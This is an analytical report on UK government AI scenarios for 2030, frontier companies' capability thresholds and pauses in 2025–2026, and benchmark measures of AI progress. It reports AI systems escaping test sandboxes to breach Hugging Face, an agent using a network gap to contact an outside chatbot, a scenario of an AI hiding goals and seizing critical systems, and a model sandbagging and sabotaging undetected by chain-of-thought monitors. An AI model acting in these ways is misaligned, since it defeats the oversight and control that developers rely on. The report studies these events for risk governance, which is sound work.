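Government foresight units can consider several futures at once. Britain's Government Office for Science, for example, has produced two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030 so that officials can test their plans against them. It wrote the first set quickly in 2023, before that November's AI Safety Summit, but did not publish it until April 2025.

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) uses the method. With help from more than 70 experts, staff listed 27 important uncertainties and sorted them into five groups: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. They then defined two extreme outcomes for each group, which gave 32 combinations. Staff discarded those that made little sense, leaving 13, and the experts voted on which five to develop into full narratives.

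The office worked with the AI Security Institute and the science department on the second set, published on 15 June 2026. It kept the general method but rewrote the evidence and the narratives, made job losses a sixth uncertainty, and replaced one scenario with a more hopeful one. The scenarios have no probabilities. They leave out any new action by the British government so that departments can add their own policies and see what difference they make.

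The five scenarios follow three trajectories for capability:

| | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Better than experts at virtually all of them |
| Length of task completed | Days, in fields such as software | A month or longer | Any length |
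| Research on AI itself | Faster, but not fully automated | Largely automated, with diminishing returns | Automated, leading to rapid self-improvement |
| Scenarios | Slow Burn; Open Frontier | Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy | Take-Off |

The scenarios that share a trajectory differ mainly in what people do with the technology. In Augmented Growth, for example, humans still supervise most tasks and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, AI has the same abilities, but companies replace so many staff that unemployment reaches recession levels.

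In Take-Off, which deals directly with loss of control, the leading AI system acquires goals during training, hides them from its developers and gains control of critical systems, while governments dismiss the warnings because they are in an arms race. The office considers this plausible enough to plan for, but the document is expressly "not a statement of policy". The officials responsible for the 420-exaFLOP target, or for any other part of the strategy, don't have to take it into account.

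At least one ministry, the Department of Health and Social Care, has assumed that advanced AI will arrive and planned only for the three scenarios in which it does. This makes its planning more demanding but leaves it less prepared for a slowdown.

### How 2026 compares with the scenarios

The low end of the first set became outdated quickly. In 2023, the office's least capable outcome for 2030 was a system limited to "call and response" under human oversight, much like the chatbots of the time. By June 2026, 14 months after publishing that outcome, the office described agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little human help. Even the slowest trajectory in the new set ends with systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

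The new set may also understate the recent pace. In its evidence on capability, the Government Office for Science says the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles about every seven months. Elsewhere it reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a success rate of around 50 percent rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or about one every three months. At a seven-month doubling time, the length would have reached only about 39 minutes.

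On the middle trajectory, AI completes tasks of a month or longer by 2030. A working month is about 167 hours, so models would need just under four more doublings from the February figure. They would reach that length in spring 2028 if task length doubled every seven months, or around the start of 2027 if it doubled every three, both well before 2030. However, the middle trajectory also requires AI to automate most of what a remote worker does, including work that is hard to check automatically. This is a good reason to heed the office's warning against reading the trajectories as an extension of any single benchmark.

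Events in AI companies and in Washington have also moved towards the faster scenarios. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement that it had met its threshold for automated research could mark the start of the Take-Off scenario, in which leading systems surpass experts from 2029. It also fits the middle trajectory, in which AI does much of the research but shortages of data and computing power limit the gains. It is harder to reconcile with a slowdown, although in both slow scenarios progress slows only after 2028.

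In the two middle scenarios, the US government has considerable influence over the leading companies by 2030 without owning them. By the end of 2026, the government was already vetting their models before release. In Take-Off, companies and governments neglect safety because of the race, whereas in reality Anthropic paused the general release of new models in November 2026 to improve its safeguards. The office had written that the real future would include elements of every scenario.

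### When a distant target year makes sense

Governments have a good reason to set distant dates. Power stations, chip factories and large data centres take years to plan and build, whatever AI can do when they open. The *UK Compute Roadmap* presents the government's computing programme as a "long-term plan" and commits up to £2 billion over the coming years. A target for 2030 or 2035 may only reflect how long construction takes, so it doesn't show that officials expect AI to stay the same until then.

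The scenarios support part of this defence. In Augmented Growth, demand for AI outstrips the electricity grid and the supply of data centres. In Transformation Economy, high energy prices and planning constraints push Britain to rely on European cloud companies, and profits go abroad. More British capacity would help in both. In Slow Burn, however, a shortage of computing power does not hold back adoption, so some of the new capacity might bring little benefit. The case for building some capacity is strong across several futures, but how much to build still depends on a forecast of AI.

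To deal with this, Japan's government sensibly intends to review its forecasts of electricity demand regularly alongside its long-range investment. It can then adjust how many more power stations it orders, even though those already under construction can't be redesigned every year.

Schools and training courses also need long plans. A child who starts school at five in 2026 will leave at 18 in 2039. But education plans depend more on what AI can do than plans for power stations do, because electricity has other uses if AI disappoints, while a skill may lose its value if AI acquires it. Clifford's plan called for tens of thousands of additional AI professionals to meet expected demand. In Transformation Economy, employers still want experienced experts but have almost stopped hiring beginners in many fields, so new graduates would have trouble getting experience. Japan's plan allows for some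 of this uncertainty, because the government will revise its definitions of five kinds of AI professional as the technology changes.

A government can hire evaluators, inspect its own computer systems or agree on a procedure for AI emergencies within months, so long construction times don't explain why a strategy lacks provisions for near-term dangers. A target year of 2030 for these measures would be a choice. Officials planning them need some view of what AI will be able to do next year.

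## What happened when models reached the thresholds

A company that writes a threshold expects a later model to have the ability it describes, and hopes to be ready for that model. Models have reached several thresholds since 2025, so it is possible to check how long each threshold's wording lasted and how much notice the company had.

Companies have usually put safeguards in place because their tests could no longer rule out a dangerous ability, and seldom because they had proved that the model had one.

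### The biology cases of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under the level-3 safeguards of its policy. It said it could not rule out, as clearly as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a biological weapon, but it had not concluded that the model could do so. Level 3 was 611 days old by then, but Anthropic had rewritten the biology threshold in October 2024, only 219 days before the release.

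When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need level-3 safeguards. It then had 87 days before that model's release to finish the filters against weapons-related answers and strengthen the protection of the model's weights. Eight days before the release, it also changed its security standard to exclude more kinds of insider from the threats covered. Anthropic was ready on time, but for a slightly easier standard than the one in force in February.

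OpenAI had a similar experience two months later. In February 2025 it wrote that its models were on the cusp of helping novices make known biological threats. In June, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it outlined plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and work with outside experts because its models were approaching the High level in biology. It released ChatGPT agent, the first system it treated as High, on 17 July, 142 days after the February warning and 29 days after the June notice.

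More than a year later, OpenAI still hadn't settled whether its models had High capability. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, scored above the level that suggests High capability on three of four biology tests. However, two of those tests may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. OpenAI kept the High label as a precaution and noted that laboratory studies with people might change its conclusion.

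### OpenAI's two cybersecurity levels

OpenAI issued its warning about cyberattacks on 10 December 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, the company said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level. Its evidence included capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November.

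OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, about two months after the warning. It judged that Astra had reached the Critical level on 1 September. High was meant to cover worse versions of existing dangers and Critical to cover unprecedented ones, yet models went from the first level to the second in only about seven months.

In December 2023, OpenAI's Critical level applied to a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the quoted phrase with "in many hardened real-world critical systems". In both versions, a model could also qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack when given a general goal.

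The newer wording is easier to satisfy because no set of tests could show that a model succeeds against all software. A company can show that a model succeeds against many systems if someone decides how many are enough, but OpenAI did not give a number.

In one of the example scenarios in OpenAI's 2023 framework, staff expect a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months, once its training finishes. They call for an urgent review, and the company stops training the model until it has adequate safeguards.

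The real events left much less time:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | The Hugging Face incident; OpenAI afterwards pauses some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out the Critical level for Astra |
| 18 August | It discloses the two-week pause, a hold on its largest planned run, and a plan to change the framework |
| 28 August | It restarts a large training run |
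| 1 September | It judges that Astra meets the threshold |
| 3 September | It releases Astra and publishes the system card |
| 20 September to 1 October | It pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 18 November | It publishes an overview of its safeguards |

The threshold lifetime was 988 days (about two years and eight months) counted from the 2023 text, or 504 days counted from the 2025 wording.

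The warning time depends on what the safeguards are for. OpenAI had 25 days between its public warning and its judgement that Astra met the threshold, and 27 days between the warning and the release, roughly a seventh of the six months in its own scenario. But OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards while a Critical model is in development, and Astra already existed on 7 August. The company had reached its conclusion the night before, after evaluations "over the past few days". For work inside the company, the warning time was therefore a few days at most.

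After the first High model, in February, OpenAI knew that models were getting better at cyberattacks, and it strengthened its filters with each later release. But nobody could tell from that model when the Critical level would arrive. OpenAI also misjudged the abilities of a model it already had. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because, by Pachocki's account, it had underestimated what the model could do.

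### How good the evidence was

The strongest evidence came from experts who tested Astra on widely used, well-protected software. They gave it source code and ordinary research tools but no hints, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents. Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that that version lacked some of the browser's usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

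The automated tests are harder to interpret. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some of them from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed too recently for Astra to have learned about them. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

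Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra successfully attacked browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

It is debatable whether Astra can do this in "many hardened" systems, and it very probably could not do it "across all software projects". Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI might have had to rely on the other way to qualify, planning new kinds of attack, and might have waited for a later model. The revised wording probably meant that the threshold was met sooner. The count of 504 days is fairer than 988 because Astra met the 2025 threshold.

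### What OpenAI did in August

On the day of the warning, OpenAI announced tighter isolation, encryption and monitoring for Astra, and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet the new controls. It also told the US government. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading AI company has committed to slowing one of its models because of what the model could do in cyberattacks.

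An accident, rather than a capability threshold, prompted the two-week pause, the best-known of the summer. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of those models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident and Astra's abilities together as reasons for slowing down. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the pause in training followed the incident, and Fortune (2026) reports the same.

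OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, which was for future versions of Astra. It restarted a large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. Four days later it announced that Astra was at the Critical level.

OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified Critical-standard safeguards. It stopped the work that fell short of the new controls but continued other training and testing of Astra. The company can argue that it kept this promise because it specified its safeguards on the same day it gave the warning. But by its own account, it spent the following weeks defining requirements as well as implementing them, so part of the time it needed to prepare went to designing the safeguards.

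In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. This expectation also proved wrong. OpenAI announced the rewrite 11 days after the warning about Astra, and released the model under the old version.

OpenAI's framework has also become more permissive about release. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI had to test a model with its safeguards switched on and show that the remaining risk was no higher than "medium", two levels below Critical, before releasing it. Since 2025, it has only had to judge that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

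### Which safeguards were ready

OpenAI had been improving its safeguards against misuse since February, so many of them already existed. This helps explain how it could release a Critical model within four weeks of the first warning. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Requests that Astra didn't refuse would still have to get past separate filters. OpenAI at first limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

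The company also had to guard against attacks the model might start on its own. Its researchers built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, with a tempting opportunity to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in in 56 percent of the runs, and Astra in none.

That result is encouraging, but it comes from a situation OpenAI already knew about. Six days after the release, the company added a statement to the system card that not observing failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

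A more serious weakness is that the monitoring relies partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating information there. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI has seen this mainly when it instructs the model to behave that way. Even so, it released Astra, its first Critical model, with a second line of defence that works less well than it did on the previous model.

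Security inside OpenAI was the least finished part. On 18 August, a significant number of tasks involving Astra still had to be moved to the safer computing environment, and on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

### An unfinished rewrite

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* notes that most of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023. OpenAI wants the new version to cover training as well as release, and to better fit the abilities of future models.

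OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. By late September, OpenAI had guidelines but was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, looks more like a finished policy. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. The most detailed account is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, when OpenAI does not yet trust a model's behaviour, it isolates and monitors the model and trains it without an internet connection. Once employees use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so its own good behaviour matters more. A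 model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

This describes what OpenAI does now and doesn't replace the thresholds. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to show how it complies with the law, doesn't replace them either, since OpenAI says in it that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. As of early December, OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework.

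Because of the delay, OpenAI's public plan no longer looks ahead in cybersecurity. A model has reached Critical, the highest level, so the next model would get the same label even if it were ten times as capable at cyberattacks. OpenAI has signed the EU Code of Practice, which requires it to define a further tier, but it may have done so only in the framework it sends to the AI Office.

### Anthropic's higher thresholds and Google's alerts

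On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. This is the only case in which a company acted mainly on what it expected from future models. Anthropic had first published a threshold for AI research 756 days earlier, and had last changed the wording in July, 125 days before the announcement.

Anthropic had also given more notice than OpenAI. In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. The company crossed this threshold less than nine months later. That was consistent with his statement, but anyone who had planned for the middle of the two-year range would have been about three months late.

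Anthropic's other advanced threshold, for new chemical and biological weapons, is still in effect. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, even though it had lowered the threshold earlier in the year. Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would reveal a sudden jump in ability ahead of time.

In Google's known cases from 2025, two models triggered early alerts, but Google did not conclude that either had reached a critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for cyberattacks, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The alerts therefore came before a threshold, as Google intended, but the warning time remains unknown until a model reaches the critical level.

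### Comparing the cases

| Threshold | Age of the first version | Age of the latest wording | Notice from the first public warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known biological weapons (May 2025) | 611 days | 219 days | 87 days |
| OpenAI, High in biology (July 2025) | 577 days | 93 days | 142 days |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity (February 2026) | About 26 months | About 10 months | About 2 months |
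| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity (September 2026) | 988 days | 504 days | 25 days |
| Anthropic, automated AI research (November 2026) | 756 days | 125 days | 259 days |

In all five cases, the company had rewritten the threshold since first publishing it, and in three it did so less than eight months before acting on it. The companies were partly describing abilities they could already see coming. That makes a definition more precise, but it also means the wording they acted on is little evidence that they could see far ahead.

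The notice was shorter than nine months every time. That might be enough to finish a set of misuse filters, but it is far less than the 24 months used earlier as an example of how long the most demanding security could take.

These figures come from only two companies, which set the thresholds, ran most of the tests and chose when to announce the results. The dates are from public statements, so staff may have known the results earlier. Most of the judgements were precautionary, so some of the models may not have had the ability, in which case the real threshold lifetime is longer.

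The table is also biased towards short lifetimes, because it leaves out thresholds that no model has reached. OpenAI's Critical level for biology, for example, also dates from December 2023, and no model had reached it almost three years later. Astra stayed below the warning score on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for this level. It came closest when predicting which variants of a harmless virus would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a warning level of 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529, so there was no progress on this test to extrapolate. OpenAI calls its warning levels preliminary, and three of the four rest partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so they may be too high or too low.

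### What the pauses gained

OpenAI's two-week pause gave its engineers time to isolate the systems in which models train and to extend monitoring to far more of them. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

There is some evidence that the work helped. According to Fortune, OpenAI did not learn of the Hugging Face breach until a week after it happened. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later.

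Stopping the agent still took two and a half hours. Under rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff should pause the activity if they cannot dismiss a highest-priority alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI has since described a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but someone must first decide to use it. The first pause in training and evaluating the company's most capable models had made the problem much easier to detect but had not removed it. OpenAI paused this work again, this time for 11 days, and added two independent barriers.

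Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, and not in response to an incident. Smaller-scale research continues. In the response by Lifland described earlier, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days across its simulations, or about 6 percent of the six weeks.

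A rough calculation, not the forecasters' own, shows why the effect can be so small. At the threefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a developer's computing power and the efficiency of its methods each rise by about 13 percent in six weeks. A training run that starts six weeks late can use both gains, which makes it about 29 percent larger in effective terms than the run it replaces. That equals six weeks of normal growth, so the developer is back on its old trend as soon as the new model is finished. Its researchers lose the new model's help in the meantime, but they still have the previous model, and other companies don't slow down.

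Gould and Bostock's estimate for the shorter 14-day wait is larger, at 37 days, because that wait applies to every new model, whereas the six-week delay happens once.

The two to three days understate how long Anthropic itself has to prepare. The staff who protect the next model get six more weeks before its training begins, which is longer than OpenAI had between its first warning about Astra and the release.

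## How fast capabilities have been measured to change

Six weeks of extra preparation is worth more when models improve slowly. The most widely quoted measure of their pace is the task time horizon, which METR expresses as the time a person would need to do the task. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person, so the horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long it can work alone.

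### From timed people to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the steps:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
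3. It runs each model six times on every task and checks the runs for cheating.
4. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 percent.

The curve has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the length of the task. A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50 percent the left side is zero, so the horizon is the length at which *β* × log₂(*t*) equals *α*.

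According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), models took two doublings of the 50 percent horizon, or about 14 months, to go from completing tasks of a given length half the time to completing them 80 percent of the time. The 80 percent horizon is therefore about a quarter of the 50 percent one. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours would complete 80 percent of half-hour tasks and, on the same curve, 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

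A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks whose length matches its 50 percent horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seven months to about four

In the first paper, the 50 percent horizon of the best models doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, from 2019 to early 2025. The 80 percent horizon doubled every 213 days. Kwa and colleagues thought the trend might have sped up since 2024.

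In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates after increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days with either set of tasks. With the larger set, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days instead of 165, and the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days instead of 109.

Most of these differences come from the tasks. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. This made the trend line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but it had no strict rule for selecting them.

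A company that needs nine months in total for testing and preparation must set its alert at 32 percent of the threshold if capabilities double every 165 days, at 23 percent if they double every 131 days, and at 12 percent if they double every 89 days.

### When models outrun the longest tasks

METR can estimate a model's time horizon well only if its tasks include many that the model fails. By early 2026 it had few such tasks left. The January set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

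The margins of error have grown along with the estimates. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 5 hours and 20 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of the second interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

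The British government's figures, a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, imply a doubling about every three months. The same interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, makes this rate uncertain. The doubling time was 3.6 months if the true horizon in February 2026 was 5.3 hours, and 2.3 months if it was 66 hours.

In May 2026, METR added a warning that its time horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR also doesn't measure every model. After that update, it still had no measurement for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April.

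In March, METR (2026) tested how much its results depend on several of its statistical modelling choices. Capping task length at eight hours lowered the 50 percent horizons by 10 to 15 percent. The 80 percent horizons should perhaps have been about 20 percent higher, though METR could not rule out any figure from zero to 50 percent.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the human task times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible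 bias that remains untested.

Such errors mostly cancel out in estimates of doubling time because they affect old and new models alike, but they matter when a company estimates how close one model is to a fixed level. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which is almost as large as the 1.3-doubling buffer a company would need for nine months of testing and preparation at the seven-month pace.

A doubling of the time horizon may also represent a larger gain in ability at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold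 increases. Almost three of the 7.5 doublings between 4 minutes and 12 hours fall below 30 minutes, so part of the fast growth since 2024 reflects a smaller gain in ability than the number of doublings suggests. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling, and frontier models have been in that range since 2025.

METR's latest revision came on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added evidence on abilities that matter for automating AI research and concluded that these were also getting harder to measure. The new task set has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at work requiring judgement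 than at coding.

### Cyberattacks

Software tasks are only indirectly related to most thresholds. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has applied METR's method to cybersecurity, using tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a practice system.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the horizon at 80 percent success. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

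AISI calculated that METR's 80 percent horizon for software had doubled every 4.2 months over roughly the same period, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The agreement is reassuring because the two organisations wrote their tasks separately, but the two sets of tasks could still share a weakness. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and it timed people on just over a third of its set.

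Those six tasks were already too easy. Mythos Preview solved all of them every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI limited each of these attempts to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, but the results understate what an attacker using more tokens could do.

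AISI also has two harder tests, called cyber ranges, in which a model attacks a small simulated company network. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed the second range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, including an earlier version of Mythos Preview. A company that tests only before a new release could miss a gain like this.

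The ranges are still easier targets than those described in the thresholds of company policies. OpenAI's two cybersecurity levels both involve well-defended targets, whereas the ranges have no active defenders and start the model with access that a real attacker would first have to obtain.

### Biology and chemistry

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests, starting in November 2023. On cyber tasks suited to an apprentice, models' average success rate rose from just over 10 percent in early 2024 to 50 percent. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 percent on the institute's biology questions and 48 percent on its chemistry questions. Models had far surpassed the biology score, and AISI described them as fast catching up in chemistry.

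AISI also tests whether models can write laboratory protocols and work out why an experiment failed, and reports considerable progress on both. It adds that knowledge alone falls far short of the help a trained researcher can give in a laboratory.

These scores have a ceiling of 100 percent, so they don't give a doubling time.

### Epoch AI's index, and a test used up in 14 months

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that harder tests can distinguish between models that score near the maximum on easier ones. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

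Epoch AI finds that the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and no model released by mid-August beat it. By then the trend line was two points above that score, a gap equal to about seven weeks of progress. It is too early to call this a slowdown, because the gap is well within the normal scatter and GPT-6 Astra came out two days after Epoch AI collected the data.

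An earlier report, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared several possible curves on four measures. The index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score showed a clear speed-up. All three are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can easily use reinforcement learning. The fourth, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed none. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not been training for. But the WeirdML data included only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

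Index points have no meaning on their own, which makes the scale less useful for setting thresholds. A company can say that its next model will probably score several points higher, but it can't say how many points separate that model from one that could help a novice make a weapon.

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how quickly a test can become useless. The best model scored about 5 percent when the tier appeared in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. A company that had chosen such a test at one yearly review would have found it nearly exhausted at the next and useless two months later.

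### How AI companies measure their own research

Companies can also look at how much of their own research AI does. These figures changed quickly in 2026 and are directly relevant to the thresholds for automated AI research.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company had its own models rate the work. A human rater might distinguish leading from assisting differently, and if the models' ratings became more lenient over those six months, part of the rise would not be real.

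Even an accurate share would not measure how fast research is going. If the 26 percent were a share of working time and Claude now did that part instantly, the other 74 percent would still take as long as before, so research overall would go about 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead, or smaller if it mostly does extra work that nobody would otherwise have done.

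In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI looked at the research tasks that its staff handed to AI agents. It estimated that in October the agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied by type of task, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

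Using real tasks is an advantage over a benchmark, but the staff choose which tasks to give the agents. The rise from 23 to 46 percent would understate the improvement if staff grew more confident and handed over harder work, and overstate it if they learned which tasks to avoid. The success rate also leaves out the time people spend checking results and repairing failures.

If success on OpenAI's tasks falls with task length as steeply as it does on METR's, an increase from 23 to 46 percent over seven months is roughly equivalent to 1.5 doublings in time horizon, or one every 4.6 months. This is close to the benchmark rates.

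Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement by testing whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's success rate rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing next steps is closer to a research scientist's work than writing code is, though a good researcher also has to decide which project to start.

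Estimates of speed itself are much less precise. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. By November, METR thought a twofold speedup was possible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied mostly on evidence that Anthropic then redacted, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation even for people who could see it.

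### Why test scores can overstate practical ability

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with these weaknesses could not replace all of Anthropic's research scientists, however long its horizon on coding tasks.

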